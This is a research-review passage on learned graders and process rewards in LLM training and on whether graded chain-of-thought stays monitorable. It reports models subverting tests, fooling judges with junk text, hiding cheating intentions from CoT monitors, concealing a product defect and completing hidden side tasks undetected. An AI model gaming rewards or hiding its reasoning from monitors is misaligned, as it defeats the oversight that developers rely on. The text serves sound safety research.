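The first two reasons fit the evidence on how accurately people and models grade steps. The third is too strong as a general claim, because training runs with several of the methods that limit a grader's influence finished without collapsing, though these runs were short. DeepSeek supports the third reason by citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied rewards for whole responses rather than individual steps.

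DeepSeek also gives no results from its attempts, and does not describe the grader or the rule that combined the grader's scores. Those details matter because summing step scores can ruin a training run even when the grader is fairly accurate. DeepSeek made the attempts before most of the remedies in the previous section existed, and it cautions that its failures do not show that the approach cannot work.

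R1's training produced one documented case of reward hacking, which involved a reward model that scored the helpfulness of the final summaries rather than the reasoning steps. As the reward rose, the model being trained did worse on Codeforces, a programming contest site. DeepSeek limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them risked hacking.

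DeepSeek's report also gives a reason for caution about small experiments. In its early runs, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters barely improved on AIME problems and became repetitive as their responses grew longer, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Some of the repetition in the small-scale experiments could come from the small size of the model being trained as well as from the grader.

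DeepSeek did judge traces when it selected data for fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. It sampled several responses to each problem from a partly trained version of R1 and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. PROF also selects training data by the quality of the trace, but DeepSeek's criteria for traces concerned readability rather than sound reasoning.

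### A reward for keeping to one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To prevent this in R1, DeepSeek added the reward mentioned earlier, which equals the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

DeepSeek tested a reward for reasoning in one language on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The model kept to one language throughout training with the reward, but increasingly mixed languages without it. The reward left mathematics results about the same and made coding results slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

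This is a rare controlled comparison in a developer's report, although the model was about a hundredth the size of R1. The language reward is also much harder to exploit than a sum of step scores, because it can never exceed 1. If a right answer is also worth 1, a right answer with half its reasoning in the wrong language earns 1.5, while a wrong answer reasoned entirely in the target language earns 1. Padding gains little too. Adding 1,000 English words to a 1,000-word trace that is 90% English raises the language reward only from 0.90 to 0.95.

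Grading mistakes are unlikely to have caused the small loss in coding, because the grader only counts words. More plausibly, the reward discourages some useful ways of reasoning. An accurate grade can therefore reduce capability if it measures something other than what helps the model solve problems.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and a grader for the grader

In November 2025, DeepSeek reported a large-scale success with a learned grader. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2, the theorem prover mentioned earlier, using the scores that a separate verifier model gave its finished proofs.

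They began with 17,503 competition problems that asked for proofs. A model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to describe any faults in a proof and then give a score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ the verifier's, its reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where *R*_format is 1 if the response follows the required format and 0 otherwise.

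This reward has a loophole. When a proof is flawed, the verifier can earn full marks by giving the right score and inventing the faults. To close the loophole, mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. It checks whether the faults named by the verifier are real and whether they justify its score. The verifier's reward then became

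$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where *R*_meta is the second grader's score for the analysis. A right score with invented faults now earns little.

The second grader's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same, so the second grader improved the verifier's explanations more than its scores. Because the second grader also supplied the reward, part of the rise could be overoptimisation.

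The prover had a related weakness. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded both parts of the response:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z), \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

*R*_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. *R*_Z is the reward for the self-assessment, which depends on how closely the prover's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and on the quality of the prover's analysis. The table shows the total reward when the format is right and the analysis gets full marks. A prover that misses faults in its proof would probably lose some marks for analysis and receive a lower total than shown.

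| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover gets more reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, but a correct proof always gets much more reward than an honest failure. The design also avoids two of the hacks described earlier. If the prover writes almost nothing and admits that it has proved nothing, its reward is at most 0.24, no more than for an honest failed attempt. Padding does not add reward because the verifier gives the whole proof one score.

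As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues kept retraining the verifier on new proofs. To label a proof automatically, they had the verifier analyse it several times and had the second grader check each analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed this check, they used that score as the label. If the second grader confirmed none of the reported faults, they labelled the proof 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. They report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

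Repeated analysis is a good defence against random mistakes. If one analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses would all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But repeating the analysis does not help with a type of flaw that the verifier never detects. The automatic labels would then train the next verifier to accept that flaw too. The prover might also miss it, because each round of its training starts from the verifier's parameters.

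The contest results suggest that such blind spots did not seriously damage the prover. Mathematicians graded its best proofs:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and partial credit on another, 73.8% of points |
| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points, compared with 90 for the best human |

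People graded these proofs, so a prover that had only learned to fool the verifier could not have earned these scores. This is strong evidence that a learned grader can supply the main reward in a large training run without ruining the model.

The results do not show how much the grader's reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not report results for an otherwise identical model trained without it. The scores also reflect a very large search. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds. Even *DeepSeek-R1* considered graders useful for search.

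In single attempts on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school competition, the prover beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. However, the verifier did the scoring, which favours a prover trained to earn high scores from it.

DeepSeekMath-V2 does not contradict the earlier conclusion about process reward models, because its verifier grades submitted proofs rather than the steps of private reasoning. Proofs also have no simple answer check, whereas R1-Zero trained on problems whose answers could be checked reliably.

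### Karpathy's account of a fooled judge

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, why process supervision had not been more successful. Karpathy replied that checking a final answer is easy but that there is no obvious way to assign partial credit automatically. He said many labs were trying to do this with language models as judges.

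He then described a training run in which a judge model scored a policy's solutions to mathematics problems. The reward jumped to a perfect score because the judge gave full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". Such text had never appeared in the judge's training data.

Karpathy said a developer could add this string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the new judge would have other weaknesses. He thought such examples would probably become harder to find after several rounds, though he was not sure. The repeated retraining in DeepSeekMath-V2 is a systematic version of this remedy.

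Karpathy did not name the developer, the model or the date, and the judge scored whole solutions instead of steps. The story is still plausible, because Tiwari and colleagues found that a string of connecting words fooled a small grader in much the same way.

He suggested that such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. That seems too pessimistic, because PURE's policy trained on a grader's scores alone for more than 200 steps before it collapsed, and its accuracy improved in the meantime.

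### DeepSeek's training in 2026

By 2026, DeepSeek was using learned graders more widely, but mainly for tasks that simple checks cannot grade. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first used GRPO to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek recommends rules and test cases for tasks whose results are easy to verify.

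For other tasks, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with a grader that reasons before it scores a response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The model being trained is also the grader, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores very robust and requires few human labels, but reports no comparison with a separate grader. A model that grades its own answers could also miss its typical mistakes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it graded its own solutions on Hard2Verify.

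DeepSeek does not say whether this grader reads private reasoning, and its account of the training does not mention a process reward model. It did use a different length penalty to train each of the model's reasoning modes. Like the language reward, a length penalty affects the reasoning trace but does not measure whether its steps are correct.

DeepSeek also gave the final model detailed feedback on its reasoning through on-policy distillation. A student model writes its own rollouts, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of a specialist teacher. With *N* teachers, the quantity to minimise is

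$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is teacher *i*, *w*ᵢ is that teacher's weight and *D*_KL is the KL divergence. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, and this stage replaced one in which its previous model had trained on a mixture of rewards.

An earlier, simpler version of the method shows how this resembles a process reward. It gives each token the advantage

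$$\log \frac{\pi_{E}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where *x* is the problem, *y*ₜ is the token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it. Suppose a student factoring 10101 has reached 481. It gives "is prime" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher gives it 0.1. Treating the phrase as one token, its advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the false claim less likely. DeepSeek found that this version often made training unstable, so it compared the two models' probabilities for every possible next token instead.

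Distillation can therefore correct a specific part of a trace without a grader that judges each step. It also limits hacking, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, and adding padding cannot lower it further. But the student learns the teacher's mistakes too, including any lucky shortcuts that outcome rewards reinforced. The method requires teachers that can already solve the problems, so other training must first produce the reasoning skills that distillation passes on.

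DeepSeek kept the combination of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in its next model (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). One company's reports don't show what other developers do, and Karpathy noted that the leading labs disclose little about their methods. Some companies also have a policy of not grading private reasoning, for safety reasons rather than capability reasons.

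## Whether graded reasoning stays a truthful record

Developers also read chains of thought to find out what a model is doing, often with a monitor, a second model that flags suspicious passages. The main safety reason for leaving private reasoning ungraded is to keep it useful for this purpose. Grading rewards a model for writing reasoning that scores well, so even a grader that never misjudges the text can teach the model to leave out what developers most need to see.

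Suppose a model has memorised that 16/64 is 1/4 but writes out the division by 16 because those steps earn points. Every step is correct, but the steps don't show how the model got its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process behind the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are looking for.

Chains of thought are incomplete records even without grading. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expressed little confidence that any frontier model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. It made the weaker claim that any reasoning missing from the text has to happen within single forward passes (the computation that produces one token), which limits how sophisticated that reasoning can be. The text should therefore be most informative on tasks the model cannot do without writing.

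### Penalising bad intentions

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment on what happens when a developer grades reasoning for good intentions. OpenAI was training a model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini on coding tasks that required it to make a set of tests pass. The model sometimes subverted the tests instead of writing working code, and it often stated this plan in its chain of thought. GPT-4o, acting as a monitor, caught far more of the cheating when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

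The researchers then lowered the reward whenever a monitor flagged the reasoning. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty. But the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the reasoning no longer revealed the intention to cheat. The monitor in this experiment could not see the model's actions, and OpenAI notes that this kind of cheating would not have been possible if the monitor had seen them.

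A simple example shows why both effects occur. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point for stating an intention to cheat, and the monitor never misreads the text.

| Attempt | Tests | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and successful | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Honest and unsuccessful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats and states the intention | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheats without stating it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

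If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, they earn 0.4 points on average. That is more than open cheating earns, so the penalty initially pushes the model towards honest work. But cheating that the model leaves out of its reasoning earns a full point, and training favours it once the model tries it often enough.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues) reports this sequence in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with a similar penalty. The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then went back to cheating while its reasoning misled the monitor.

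### When the two rewards conflict

A reward on the output affects the reasoning only by favouring reasoning that helps produce a high-scoring output, whereas a reward on the reasoning acts directly on its wording. The two rewards conflict when the output reward favours a behaviour that the model cannot describe truthfully without losing reward for its reasoning. In the coding example, they conflict only because cheating passes the tests. If the developer fixed the tests so that cheating failed, the model could describe the best strategy honestly without losing reward.

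Some rewards on reasoning create no such conflict. For example, DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, but the model's reasoning could still express any intention in English or Chinese.

A length penalty is riskier, because a short trace has less room for a full account of the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly on science questions. Its median trace shrank from 886 to 256 tokens and its accuracy stayed about the same, but the shorter traces left out text that a monitor might need. A judge model rated the traces for coverage, meaning whether they contain the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer, and the rating fell from 0.89 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

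### Company policies and accidental grading

OpenAI recommends that developers of frontier models avoid strong supervision of the chain of thought. If the raw reasoning is unsuitable for users, it suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it up. According to a later post, OpenAI already uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect misbehaviour in its frontier models and internal agents. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes a milder recommendation. It asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which it warns may be fragile.

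Anthropic also aims not to train against chains of thought, though it has selected some fine-tuning data using filters that read them. During the training of Mythos Preview, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the code that computes rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the 8% figure for all three models.

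Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, a model tries to complete a hidden task alongside its main one. In attempts with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may not be the cause, since Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and Mythos Preview is also a more capable model.

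Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the second independent incident at the company. It argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the problem. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains it is about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error in training Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it.

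OpenAI discovered similar accidents in its own training after building a system to detect them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts. According to Redwood's review, OpenAI concluded that substantial harm was unlikely for three reasons:

- Access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the rewards that the graders gave.
- A monitorability score from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
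- OpenAI graded reasoning deliberately in several experiments, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

The reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. But the tests could miss small effects. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, which would make a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning hard to detect.

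The reviewer gives an example of how a small effect could matter. Suppose 1.5% of rollouts are affected, the model mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowers the reward only when the goal is mentioned. The grader would then penalize 15 rollouts in a million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, which would leave its monitorability score the same.

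Whether 15 in a million is enough to matter depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If the run had ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, about 150 million of them would be in those rollouts. The reviewer thinks the affected training plausibly exceeds what almost any published experiment has used, but an arithmetic mistake in the review overstates the share tenfold, at 150 in a million, which weakens this argument. OpenAI's deliberate experiments are reassuring about the properties they measured, but rare mentions of harmful goals could be more sensitive to training.

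The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed such mentions. If it did, the reasoning would probably still reveal most attempts to do damage, but more of the evidence that the model had harmful goals at all would be lost.

### Output rewards can change the reasoning too

One reply to the objection is that leaving the reasoning ungraded does not keep it truthful either. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks. They rewarded right answers and penalised certain content in the output but not in the chain of thought. In all three tasks, the content became rarer in the chain of thought as well.

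They identify two reasons why training a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. First, the same parameters produce both, so training the model to write harmless-looking outputs can make all its text look more harmless. Second, the output depends on the reasoning before it, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking output more likely and is reinforced when that output is rewarded. GRPO makes this easy because it applies the output's reward to the private reasoning too.

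Drori and colleagues tested two remedies. One uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output, and the other stops the output penalty from affecting the reasoning. Together, they eliminated the problem in one task and greatly reduced it in another without lowering the reward. In the third task, the reasoning stayed informative but the reward fell almost to zero.

The three tasks are not equally good evidence of concealment. In the polynomial-factoring task, the model actually stopped writing the penalised working. The researchers acknowledged in a discussion of the paper that this was a change in the style of reasoning, not concealment.

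In two of the three main tasks Anwar and colleagues studied, a loophole let wrong or empty answers earn full reward. As the model learned to use the loophole, its reasoning became less informative about its answers and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. This happened with a plain task reward, which did not penalise the reasoning or the style of the output.

Accidental grading may therefore be a minor influence on current models. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because their thinking is not clearly separated from their output, so training one affects the other. Models also learn from the transcripts of earlier models and could inherit their habits. *Monitoring Monitorability* adds that larger models may rely less on written reasoning. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new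 Astra model* reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. Any of these influences could have contributed.

None of this justifies adding a grade for good intentions. When Anwar and colleagues added a monitor's penalty to the task reward, the monitor's accuracy fell further in all three tasks.

### Training for truthful reasoning

Dietz argues that *Deliberative Credit Assignment* would favour faithful reasoning without rewarding it directly. The reviewer sees only the text, so it can credit the right steps only if the text shows how the model solved the problem. The model would therefore learn more from faithful reasoning, which Dietz expects to become more common as a result.

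No one has reported a test of this, and the argument has a gap because training reinforces steps that earn more credit than their alternatives, whether or not they make the next update more informative. If the model remembers that 16/64 is 1/4 and writes out the division afterwards, the answer check awards the full reward and the reviewer credits the division. Dietz acknowledges that justifying an answer afterwards may be good enough for some problems, but doubts that it would work for complex ones.

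Anwar and colleagues propose a more direct method and have tested it. They reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For rollout *i*, with problem *x*, reasoning *z*ᵢ and output *o*ᵢ, the reward is based on

$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}\pi(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

where *G* is the number of rollouts on the problem. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but only 0.2 on average across the group's traces, the result is log 4, or about 1.4. If the output is equally likely whichever trace comes before it, the result is zero. The method also adjusts for the length of the output and caps the reward.

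The researchers combined this reward with the task reward and the monitor's penalty. Cheating stopped during training on the programming task and never began on the mathematics task. It decreased but did not stop on the third task, translating mathematical statements into Lean.

The method also partly repaired the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to reason briefly. Coverage rose from 0.74 to 0.86 with no loss of accuracy, but the median trace grew from 256 to 598 tokens. In another test, the researchers applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to conceal a product defect and hide its reasons for doing so. After 200 training steps, outright denials fell from 75.7% to 0%, and a monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%.

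These results are promising, but the reward measures a link between the text and the output, not between the text and the computation behind the output. A justification written after the model has settled on an answer also makes that answer predictable. Anwar and colleagues prove that a link between text and output is necessary for reasoning to help a monitor, but not sufficient.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning*, propose a related reward that involves cutting a trace short and having other models continue from it. Their theory is that reasoning other models can follow is more likely to be faithful. They note that training for faithfulness often makes models worse at the task.

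### Valid steps and good intentions

A proof is valid however the model found it, so a grader that checks validity assesses what the developer wants. A stated intention is useful only as evidence of what the model will do, and that evidence weakens once the model is rewarded for stating good intentions or hiding bad ones. A model can also leave out an intention more easily than a long calculation it needs to write down, because it can cheat without first writing that it will.

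OpenAI's 2025 result is therefore only weak evidence about a grader that checks whether 64 ÷ 16 is 4. If that grader ignores statements that are not mathematical claims, it gives the model no reason to hide a plan to cheat. A grader that reads the whole trace may not ignore them. The reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested responded to style as well as mathematics, and a language-model judge might mark down an alarming remark even if its instructions mention only correctness. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1, which covered the chain of thought, is much closer to what OpenAI tested.

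Grading for validity could also teach a model to hide its method when a shortcut gives the right answer but the grader rejects it. A model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s would get a higher reward if it kept using the trick but wrote out a proper division. Models are most likely to hide shortcuts they can carry out without writing, such as recalling an answer. A numerical search that takes dozens of steps would be harder to leave out.

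The experiments with process rewards in mathematics measured accuracy and sometimes the validity of the steps, but not whether the model used the method it wrote down. Researchers could begin to test this by changing an intermediate result in a trace, having the model continue from there, and checking whether its answer changes to match. They would need to compare models trained with and without step grades, since a model could keep its original answer either by ignoring the written steps or by noticing the change and correcting it.
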